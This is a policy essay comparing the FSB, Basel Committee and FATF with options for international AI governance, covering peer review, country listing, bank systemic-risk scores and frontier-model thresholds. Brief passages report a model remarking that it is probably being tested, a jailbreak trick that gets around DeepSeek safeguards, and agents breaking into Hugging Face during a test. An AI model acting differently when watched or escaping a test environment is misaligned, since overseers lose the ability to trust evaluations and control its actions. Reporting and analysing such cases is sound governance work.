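The FSB has been writing about AI since 2017, when it first assessed how the technology might affect financial stability. Its newest text, the draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), is the closest example of what its methods produce for AI. The draft, published on 10 June 2026, contains 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Four cover how a firm's board and managers oversee AI, six cover the stages of an AI system from choosing a model to monitoring it in use, and the last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers.

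| Stage | Basel III common equity rule | FSB practices on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | December 2009 | 10 June 2026 |
| Time for comments | Four months | Six weeks |
| Evidence from firms | Confidential data from 263 banks | Case studies, and input from firms and their technology vendors |
| Final version | December 2010 | 15 October 2026 |
| National rules | Expected, with full effect from January 2019 | Not expected |

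Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official who chairs the FSB committee responsible, said in the FSB's press release (2026) that members had worked on "an accelerated timeframe" to keep up with AI. Four months from draft to final text is very quick compared with Basel standards, and the FSB achieved it partly by asking for less. The draft offers a "menu" of practices, and the FSB wrote that it did not intend to establish an international standard, prescribe an approach or influence which technology a firm chooses. Smaller firms may use only the practices that are relevant to them.

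Even so, the guidance may influence how supervisors treat banks, as Freas, Werry and Simon (2026) expect in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, a note for clients of the law firm Skadden. An examiner can ask why a bank has ignored a practice that the examiner's own authority helped to write, which puts some pressure on the bank even without a rule.

In one case study, Freas and colleagues describe a midsize bank that used generative AI to draft credit proposals. This cut the time from more than a day to 15 minutes, but the tool extracted financial data correctly only about 80% of the time. Another bank built a new trading model and postponed it after finding that it did not consistently beat the old one. The banks had a commercial reason to find these faults themselves, since they would have borne the losses, but a developer whose model helps someone else break into a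 hospital may not bear the losses in the same way.

Banks also told the FSB that they often can't see what data an AI vendor trained its model on or how the vendor uses the bank's own data, though they remain legally responsible for what the model does. Bank supervisors mostly can't inspect the model either. They can require a bank to write better contracts or stop using a supplier, which may eventually persuade the supplier to disclose more.

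Industry had a large part in the consultation. The list of responses that the FSB (2026) published includes banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain. The GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, asked that the practices and case studies not turn into prescriptive rules. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, broadly agreed with the draft's account of the risks in its *Response to Consultation*. It called the account comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution", although the FSB is responsible for the whole financial system.

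The final text was stricter on AI agents, the subject that had changed most over the summer. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, attributes the change to the consultation comments, firms' growing interest in using agents, and the particular risks and controls involved. The text now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB also warned that an agent's abilities can change after deployment, especially if it gets new tools or instructions, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The consultation therefore strengthened part of the text, though the trade bodies kept what they cared about most, that the advice is voluntary.

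### Bailey's letters on frontier models

The FSB said in June that it had not developed the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models. Andrew Bailey, its chair, addressed those risks in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026 before their meeting in Asheville. He wrote that such risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

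Bailey's most immediate concern was cyberattacks. Frontier models could make attacks faster, larger and cheaper, and many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could shake confidence in the whole system. Wealth Professional reports that he also expected defenders to find more flaws in their software and have to fix them faster, and that hurried fixes can cause failures if firms don't have time to test them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines.

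Most of this is ordinary work for financial supervisors, and some had already begun. Canada's banking supervisor said in an April bulletin that Mythos could find and exploit flaws "at machine speed". It relied on three guidelines that already applied to Canadian banks, on technology, operational risk and outside suppliers. The supervisor could tell banks within weeks to prepare for Mythos because it needed no new powers.

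But Bailey also wrote that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models, and that safe release on a global basis "should in my view be a priority". The FSB's members can't deliver this, and the words "in my view" may have been a courtesy or a sign that they had not agreed on the point. In its summary of the letter, the FSB (2026) said only that it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise".

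The FSB can tell the G20 that frontier models are a weakness in the financial system, as Bailey did, but its members have authority over financial firms, not AI developers. The EU and Britain have given financial authorities some oversight of technology companies that are critical to finance, such as cloud providers, and could perhaps extend it to a developer whose models many banks rely on. That would help keep the banks' services running, but it would do little about criminals who use the developer's models to attack banks, or about models that no bank has bought.

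Bailey's October letter again listed AI among the main risks, next to volatile government bonds and private credit. The work it announced was about financial firms. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports from the board's announcement that safe adoption of AI across the financial system will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027. Bailey had taken a similar approach in a letter the FSB published a year earlier, where he discussed AI as a matter of adoption by financial firms.

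## Peer review and pressure on states that fall short

The FSB expects governments to write most financial standards into law, but not its AI practices. Members often fall behind, so the financial bodies have procedures to identify those that do. The FSB, the Basel Committee and the FATF all have officials from some countries examine others. They differ mainly in what happens to a country that does badly.

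| | FSB peer review | Basel consistency assessment | FATF mutual evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three to five officials for a country, seven or eight for a theme | Bank supervisors from other members | Legal, financial and police experts from other countries |
| Subject | Progress on one or two topics | Whether national bank rules match the Basel text | Laws, and the results they produce |
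| Verdict | Recommendations without grades | One of four grades | Ratings on 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes |
| Consequence | A progress note after one or two years | Further monitoring | Follow-up reports, and a public list for the worst cases |

### How the FSB reviews its members

The FSB has run peer reviews since 2010 and makes them a condition of membership, according to the FSB's *Peer Reviews* page. A thematic review covers one subject in every member jurisdiction. A country review covers one or two subjects in one jurisdiction and does not assess that jurisdiction's overall compliance with international standards.

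Under the FSB's handbook for reviewers (2017), a committee chooses the topics of a peer review in consultation with the country under review. The country answers a questionnaire within two months, and the review team visits briefly and drafts a report of about 15 pages. Each reviewer works for five or six weeks, spread over six to nine months, at their employer's expense. The country sees the draft before the committee does, and its officials speak first when the committee discusses it.

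The plenary then approves the report and the FSB publishes it. Consensus has a looser meaning here than in the FSB's other decisions, and in the handbook's words "dissenters do not stand in the way of a decision". A single jurisdiction can't block a report that a clear majority supports, but it can have its disagreement printed in it, much as under the OECD convention that Ramos recommends as a model. It can ask for highly market-sensitive information to be removed, but not findings that are only embarrassing.

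A year or two later, the country sends the committee a short note on its progress. If progress has been slow, the handbook suggests nothing harsher than a letter from the FSB's chair, a discussion with the plenary, or publication of the FSB's concerns on its website.

The FSB plans about three country reviews a year, so a full round takes eight years. A country reviewed at the end of 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2, would be due for another review around the end of 2026.

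The reviews do find serious gaps. In October 2026 the FSB published a thematic review of its standards for closing failing banks without a bailout, which the G20 leaders had endorsed in 2011. Fewer than half of the jurisdictions had emergency funding that was clearly defined, large enough and quick to deploy, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. After fifteen years of monitoring, members knew what was missing, but most had still not provided it.

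Quarles's interim review of the FSB's monitoring found a similar pattern elsewhere. The FSB reported that many members still lacked legal powers to wind up large banks, or rules to keep money market funds from running out of cash in a panic. In the foreword to the FSB's (2026) annual report, published in March, Bailey made better monitoring a priority. But monitoring may not be the main problem, because the FSB already knew which members were late, and Quarles's final report found that most causes of delay lay in national law and politics.

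### The Basel Committee's grades

The Basel Committee began grading its members in 2012, under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. A country's supervisors first compare their rules with the Basel text. A team of supervisors from other members then questions them, visits the country, and lists the places where the national rules are weaker. The team uses data from the country's banks to estimate how much each weakness inflates their capital ratios. The committee grades each part of the rules, and the rules as a whole, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. It publishes the report with the country's reply.

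Brazil, China and Switzerland improved their grades by amending regulations while the assessors were still at work. Bank supervisors can often make such changes on their own authority, and they have to face the same colleagues at the next meeting.

In December 2014 the committee graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant, the only overall grade that low for any member. Eight of the 14 parts complied fully, but two departures from the Basel text contributed heavily to the low grade. EU law let banks hold about 24% less capital against loans to small and medium-sized companies. It also exempted many derivative trades with companies, pension funds and governments from a capital charge for the risk that the other side's credit would worsen.

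Both departures had been deliberate choices by elected politicians, who wanted cheap credit for small firms. The EU widened the discount for small firms in 2019 and kept both when it revised its rules again in 2024. No other member restricted European banks because of the grade, and the committee had no power to impose a penalty.

The grades also cover only the text of the rules. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had not been subject to the full Basel liquidity requirement since American regulators relaxed their rules in 2019. The exemption did not breach the standard, which applies to internationally active banks.

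### The last part of Basel III

The Basel Committee agreed the last part of Basel III in December 2017, including a rule that stops banks from using their own models to cut their risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach. Members were to start applying these rules in January 2022, but the committee delayed the start by a year because of the pandemic.

| Jurisdiction | What it did with the 2017 package |
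|---|---|
| European Union | Applied most of it from January 2025 and postponed the rules on trading risk twice, the second time to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Set January 2027 as the start, with a further year for banks that use their own models of trading risk |
| United States | Proposed rules in July 2023 that would have raised the largest banks' requirements by about 16%, outlined a version of about 9% in September 2024, adopted neither and started again |

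Banks campaigned for a long time against the American proposal, and then a new president took office. Britain and the EU put off their rules partly because they did not know what the United States would do, and neither wanted its banks to face stricter rules than their American competitors. Canada, which now wants a stability board for AI, had moved earlier than most, but in February 2025 its supervisor halted increases in the limit on banks' models until further notice.

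Members watched each other closely, as the system intends, but the peer pressure slowed them to the pace of the slowest large member. AI developers compete at least as directly as banks do, so if Washington ignored an AI standard, other governments would probably have the same excuse to delay.

### The FATF's lists

A FATF evaluation takes about a year and a half. The country first sends evidence on its laws. A team of experts from other countries then spends about two weeks interviewing police, prosecutors, supervisors and banks. The team gives one set of ratings for whether the laws meet the FATF's 40 recommendations and another for how well the system achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting money launderers and seizing their profits. FATF members discuss the ratings, and can change them, before publishing the report.

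A country with very poor ratings usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the FATF puts it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and agrees a plan with deadlines. The country comes off the list after completing the plan and receiving another visit. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, which are North Korea, Iran and, since October 2022, Myanmar. The FATF asks all governments to make banks apply stricter checks on these three countries, and to take further countermeasures against North Korea and Iran. It does not ask for stricter checks on grey-listed countries, though banks often apply them.

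South Africa is a G20 member that has been through this process. It got a poor evaluation in October 2021 and amended several laws in December 2022. By its treasury's count, it had dealt with 59 of 67 problems. The FATF still put it on the grey list in February 2023, with a 22-step plan that mostly required results, such as more investigations of serious money laundering. South Africa came off the list in October 2025.

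Researchers disagree about how much listing a country reduces the flow of money into it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper covering 89 emerging and developing countries, estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that the number of interbank payments a listed country received fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect of listing on capital flows.

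The largest estimate needs the most caution, because countries that the FATF lists often have other troubles that would drive investors away, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of those troubles from the effect of listing. The evidence that listing affects legislation is stronger. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard. The effect was stronger where a country depended more on international finance, which suggests that governments were responding to banks and investors as well as to diplomatic embarrassment.

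### Why banks act on a FATF listing

A bank outside the United States usually needs an account with an American bank to settle payments in dollars. Trager attributes the FATF's influence to this dependence. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to settle dollar payments. Many banks therefore leave blacklisted countries, and business with grey-listed ones becomes more expensive.

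Two cases show why the fear is reasonable. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States nearly $9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and New York's regulator suspended some of its dollar clearing for a year. In February 2018 the US Treasury merely proposed to cut off the Latvian bank ABLV over money laundering. Customers withdrew their money, and ten days after the proposal the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail.

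The FATF imposed neither punishment itself. It publishes a list, which banks take seriously mostly because they fear American fines and need dollar accounts at American banks. The EU's Basel grade carried no comparable threat, since no bank or investor risked a fine for dealing with a European bank. The FATF's lists also hurt innocent people, because a bank that stops serving a whole country cuts off its migrant workers and small exporters as well as its money launderers.

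### Certifying countries for AI

Trager wants an AI standards body to use trade in AI, including chips, cloud computing and the most capable models, to put pressure on states that fall short, much as the FATF relies on banks.

Refusing trade is expensive, so each government would prefer the others to do it. To address this, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggested in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that, after some lead time, a country could keep its certificate only if its own laws contained the trade restrictions. A government that went on selling to an uncertified country would risk its own access to everyone else's market. Sanctions normally require governments to act together, but under this proposal they would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. The FATF already does something like this when its evaluators check whether a country makes its banks treat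 listed countries with more caution.

Cutting off business with states that fall short works if most of the market already takes part in the regime, and AI differs from banking here. Thousands of banks each decide whether a small listed country is worth the trouble, and most decide it isn't. Only a handful of companies sell advanced chips, and their largest potential buyers include China, so refusing to sell means giving up a lot of money. On 9 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could export its H200 processors to China if it paid a 25% fee on the sales (Babic and Wong 2026), which gives the US government a financial reason to allow more of them.

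Chip companies fear fines. The American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for breaking US export rules by supplying the Chinese company Huawei. But these fines enforce American law, which Washington uses for its own purposes. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, in coordination with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, the closest precedent for certifying whole countries. The Trump administration withdrew the scheme within months.

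Its replacement, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with eleven signatories. Its members include Britain, as well as Japan and South Korea, whose exports Trager would use as leverage. Pax Silica, though, is meant to compete with China over the AI supply chain, and the Atlantic Council describes it as more transactional than earlier American efforts. Countries qualify by offering minerals, engineers or chip factories, regardless of their safety rules.

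Middle-sized economies could still try to use their exports as leverage without Washington's support, but the United States could retaliate if they targeted it. The Dutch lithography machines on Trager's list, for example, use light sources that their manufacturer, ASML, builds in San Diego, so the American government could halt production of the machines by cutting off that supply.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose putting pressure on companies instead of countries. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would require AI developers to undergo safety tests before release and independent audits as a condition of access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). No government would have to declare US regulation inadequate. An American developer would have to meet the conditions or lose customers, just as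 a foreign bank has to meet local rules to open a branch.

A large market makes the threat of a sales ban credible, though developers have sometimes chosen to stay out of such markets. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because of the regulatory environment. A ban also does little about models whose weights anyone can download, or about attacks by models never sold in the country.

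### Laws that anyone can read

Trager thinks his body could do without inspectors because laws are public, and his example is an American duty to report AI incidents.

That example is already complicated. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, and Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. Most other U.S. states have no such rule. An official looking for a federal statute would find none, and one who counted the task force's announcement would have to judge whether it was binding.

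*For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) describes the White House's June 2026 order on frontier models as relying on voluntary measures, so the order would not settle the question either.

The EU's laws are easier to find, but some of them are not in force yet. Haggard and McKinney report that the EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because the standards and tools for checking compliance were not ready. It left the rules for general-purpose models intact. A reviewer would have to decide whether a country that passes a law but postpones it has adopted the standard.

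The FATF once concentrated on laws too. It added the second set of ratings in 2013, after finding that countries could pass model legislation and still convict hardly anyone. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. It also reported that 52% had the laws needed to identify companies' real owners, but only 9% were achieving the intended results.

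Cryptocurrency rules are a closer comparison with AI, because governments were regulating a new technology that crosses borders. Wagman writes that more than 120 countries have adopted the framework she helped to shape. But in April 2025, six years after extending its rules to the sector, the FATF rated only 40 of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed as largely compliant with its crypto standard.

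An AI body could rate countries on results, as the FATF does, but the results would be harder to measure. FATF evaluators can look at convictions and seized assets, whereas good supervision of AI developers may produce only the absence of a disaster, which could also be luck. Evaluators could instead count how many models a regulator had tested and how often it had asked for changes, and check whether it had punished a company for hiding an incident. They would have to interview regulators and companies, which takes more work than reading statutes but much less than inspecting a data centre. Trager and colleagues would also let the organisation monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff.

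### Who would list the United States or China

The FATF has listed several G20 members, including Argentina and Indonesia in the early 2010s, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. The largest powers have fared better. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for preventing criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies, but the country's other ratings were good enough that it did not come close to being listed. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

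In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force found that China had not met, or had only partly met, 18 of its 40 recommendations, two short of the number that would have triggered the procedure that leads to the grey list. The thresholds are public, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but borderline ratings are negotiable and a large country can send a large delegation to argue about them.

Politics affects the FATF's lists more openly in other cases. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not list Russia despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list, and in 2021 India's foreign minister claimed credit for keeping it there.

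An AI body would face this problem in its first year, because the United States and China, whose rules matter most, are also the countries that others would least like to offend. If both belonged, they could use their weight against a bad rating, and a looser form of consensus like the FSB's would help only if other members were willing to outvote them. If neither belonged, the members could list both and then find that they had barred themselves from using the best models. The United States would be more likely than China to fail a check of national laws, since its federal government relies on voluntary commitments. In practice, the body would probably list countries with little AI development, where a listing would do the least for safety.

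One way around this is to rate states without listing those that fall short. The EU faced no consequences for its failing grade, but the committee published it, so anyone arguing for stricter European rules can still cite it. A published assessment of American AI oversight, including the US government's reply, might be useful to members of Congress and state legislators, whatever the White House thought of it.

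### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

The closest equivalent to such reviews in AI is the reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process, in which companies report on themselves. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire based on the G7's voluntary code of conduct. Developers use it to describe how they identify risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, among other things. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify or rate them.

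Twenty organisations had answered by the time the OECD analysed the first round that September. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. The companies answered in their own words, so one might describe a test in detail where another named only a policy, but the reports at least contain claims that somebody could check later. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* counts the Hiroshima process among several frameworks whose guidance is outpacing its implementation.

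Like reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process, an FSB review begins with a questionnaire, which the jurisdiction under review fills in. The reviewers then read the underlying documents, ask further questions, visit, and publish a report that the jurisdiction can't veto. The Hiroshima process has none of these later steps.

The G7 could add those steps without creating a new body. A team of seven or eight officials from the AI institutes could take one subject, such as how developers isolate agents during hacking tests, and compare the answers of every company that filed. The break-ins of summer 2026 would give them plenty to ask about. Judging by the FSB's handbook, such a review would take six to eight weeks of each team member's time over nine to twelve months.

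Getting the further answers would be harder. When an FSB review needs confidential information about firms, national authorities collect it and share it with the team under a confidentiality agreement. Most governments can't demand such information from AI developers, so an AI review team would need the companies' consent to see anything unpublished. It could still name the companies that refused to answer. Chinese developers, and any American developer that had never filed a report, would be outside the exercise unless they volunteered.

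## Measuring systemic risk in banks and in AI

Officials would have to choose which AI developers to review. The FSB makes a similar choice every November, when it lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage around the world. A bank's place on the list depends mainly on a score that outsiders can calculate from published figures. Governments could use several measures for AI, some of them already in law, but none identifies dangerous developers as well as the score identifies these banks.

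### How a bank gets on the list

The method is in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of its rulebook. Each year the world's 75 or so largest banks give their supervisors 13 figures, which fall into five categories of equal weight:

- size, meaning everything the bank has lent, invested or promised
- interconnectedness, such as what it owes other financial firms and what they owe it
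- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be to replace as a handler of payments, securities and trades
- complexity, such as its derivatives and the assets that are hard to value
- cross-border activity, meaning its claims and debts outside its home country

For each figure, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all the banks in the sample, which stands in for the world total. It expresses the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a 3% share is 300 points. It then averages the results within each category, giving a few of them less weight, and averages the five categories. The table shows this calculation for an invented bank.

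| Category | Share of the total | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 2% | 200 |
| Substitutability | 4% | 400 |
| Complexity | 3% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | 5% | 500 |
| Average | 3.4% | 340 |

A bank with 130 points or more goes on the list. The list has five levels, called buckets, and banks in higher buckets must hold more common equity. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page gives the bucket boundaries, and Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) lists the banks that the FSB named on 25 November 2026.

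| Bucket | Points | Extra common equity, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, MUFG and Santander |

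The invented bank's 340 points put it in the third bucket, so it needs extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €1 trillion, that is €20 billion on top of the €70 billion required by the ordinary 7%. The top bucket is empty on purpose, because its surcharge is meant to discourage the largest banks from growing into it.

The 29 banks are the same as in 2025. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and MUFG moved down one. The Federal Reserve sets the surcharges for American banks itself.

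Supervisors can override the formula, but only in exceptional cases. A bank's home supervisor needs stronger evidence to argue for a lower requirement than for a higher one, while foreign supervisors need stronger evidence to argue for a higher one. Each side therefore needs stronger evidence for the outcome that would favor its own banks. An AI board could adopt this rule for disputes about American and Chinese developers, whatever measure it used.

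### What the score misses

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Credit Suisse was in the lowest bucket in November 2022, four months before the Swiss government arranged its rescue. Silicon Valley Bank was never on the list, yet American authorities treated its failure in 2023 as a systemic risk and protected all its depositors.

The score also compares banks only with each other. The total exposures of the banks in the sample grew from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. A 1.3% share of the total, which gives a bank 130 points in that category, was about €860 billion in 2013 and €1.46 trillion in 2024. If every bank doubled in size, no bank's score would change, even though the financial system might be much more dangerous.

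In 2013 the Basel Committee found that its substitutability category had more effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and the safekeeping of securities, so it capped the category at 500 points. A bank with 9% of these services therefore gets the same score for them as a bank with 5%, even though the first would be harder to replace.

Banks can also lower their scores deliberately. The figures for most banks describe a single day, usually 31 December, so a bank can cut its activity in the last weeks of the year and rebuild it in January. Suppose the invented bank wants to cut its score from 340 points to 329, which would move it to the second bucket and lower its required common equity by €5 billion. The face value of derivatives has a weight of one-fifteenth in the score. If the bank cut nothing else, its share of these contracts would have to fall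 from 3% to about 1.35%, a reduction of roughly €12 trillion. But face values are far larger than the money at stake, and the bank could spread the cuts over other figures. An 11-point drop is also within the normal range, since the ECB (2023) reported estimates that using year-end figures lowers scores by 6 to 20 points.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022 to find out whether the G-SIB score was causing banks to cut back at year end. Banks close to a bucket boundary gain most from lowering their score. After the surcharges took effect in 2016, those banks began cutting derivatives at year end much more than the others, though the two groups had behaved similarly before. Naylor and colleagues attributed about half of the yearly fall in these contracts, some €30 trillion, to the score. They were less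 sure of its effect on short-term loans backed by securities. They also cite an estimate that up to 13 EU banks had lower capital requirements than they should have had between 2014 and 2020, and that three of those stayed off the G-SIB list altogether.

The Basel Committee called the practice "unacceptable" in 2018. The Basel Committee (2024) proposed using averages over the whole year, and the Basel Committee (2026) published its final changes in October, when it also began a consultation on the scoring method as a whole. Regulators therefore took eight years to deal with a known trick, even in a measure made of audited figures. Developers of AI models would have the same reason to stay just below a threshold, and regulators would have less information to check them against.

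### Training compute

Most laws on frontier models start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The laws use powers of ten for these numbers. For example, 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, is roughly half of what the research institute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022.

| Law | Threshold | Duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and safety test results to the federal government |
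| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish information on each model's risks and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety plan |

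A model above the EU's threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds of this kind in 2024 as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine. Compute is the only measure that a developer can calculate before training begins.

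But compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI published neither figure, so outsiders could only estimate them. The company had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, which improved models at lower cost at the time. It rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for chemical and biological weapons, but applied its high-risk precautions to the reasoning version of GPT-5. If so, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as the greater risk.

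A model can also do better if it uses more computing power to answer a question, but the legal thresholds do not count that computing power. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation found that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on its test of abstract puzzles with a normal amount of computing power and 87.5% with about 172 times as much.

Thresholds based on computing power can also miss specialised models that may pose serious risks. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used models called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. These viruses infect only bacteria, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. The largest Evo model was trained with about 2×10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold. The American order's lower threshold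 for biology would have covered it, but that order was no longer in force.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date, but in the opposite direction from the bank score, because they cover more models every year. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest one would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, which a board could manage. But a relative threshold has the same fault as the bank score. It would exempt a model that was dangerous in 2026 once other models became much larger, even though the older model would be no safer.

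### Revenue

California uses revenue to exempt small companies from the heavier duties. The rule combines the revenue of affiliated companies, much as the Basel Committee scores a whole banking group. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for going further and regulating large developers at the company level instead of by the features of each model, with research spending as one possible test of which developers to cover.

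Size is a useful measure of a bank's systemic risk because a large bank's failure usually does more damage than a small one's. The link is weaker for AI. In March 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the theoretical income from its two main models at about $205 million a year and said that its real income was much lower. Unless its affiliates earned a great deal more, it was well under California's revenue threshold. Yet its reasoning model R1 had unsettled global stock markets a few weeks earlier. That September, NIST reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. NIST promotes American interests and was assessing a competitor, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the test.

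Some developers have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the harm governments worry about. They can show, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network or help a beginner make a pathogen. It is hard to decide, however, when a model has crossed a risk threshold.

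In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. It had not established that the model needed those safeguards. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. These were sensible precautions, but a regulator would find it hard to impose them on a company that interpreted its own uncertain results more optimistically.

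METR tries to produce a more general figure. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In August 2025 it estimated GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, with a range from about one hour to almost four and a half. In June 2026 METR gave three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said the figures were not robust. If a law had set a limit between the lowest and highest of these, the regulator's choice of figure would have decided whether the law applied. A time horizon is also only an indirect measure of danger, because it measures how well a model does long tasks, mostly in software.

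Nguyen and colleagues describe the general problem as the lack of a settled science of frontier assessment. A test no longer separates models once most of them get nearly everything right. Results often come without a statement of uncertainty, and a certificate may be wrong after the developer changes the system. A model may also detect that it is being tested, a difficulty with no parallel in banking. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes produced remarks that it was probably being tested, so its behaviour in tests may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

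### Reach and dependence

A board could instead measure how many people and organisations rely on a developer, which comes closest to what Basel means by substitutability. The EU already counts users for some purposes. When the Commission considers models below the AI Act's compute threshold, one factor it weighs is a model's impact on its market, which the Act presumes is high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The EU's separate law on online platforms applies stricter rules above 45 million monthly users.

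Such a measure would have been useful in June 2026, when American export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Governments could have seen in advance which of their hospitals, banks and ministries would be affected. But it would need data that few governments have. The FSB reported in October 2025 that financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how the firms they supervise use AI, even though they can demand answers from those firms.

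The number of people who use an AI system is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with AI doing most of the work. Only one group among the tool's very large number of users did this damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's own test, so counting OpenAI's customers would not have helped anyone predict the attack.

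### Why banks are easier to score

The bank score adds up 13 figures from audited balance sheets. Supervisors had good reasons to choose these figures, because they know from many past failures how losses spread between banks.

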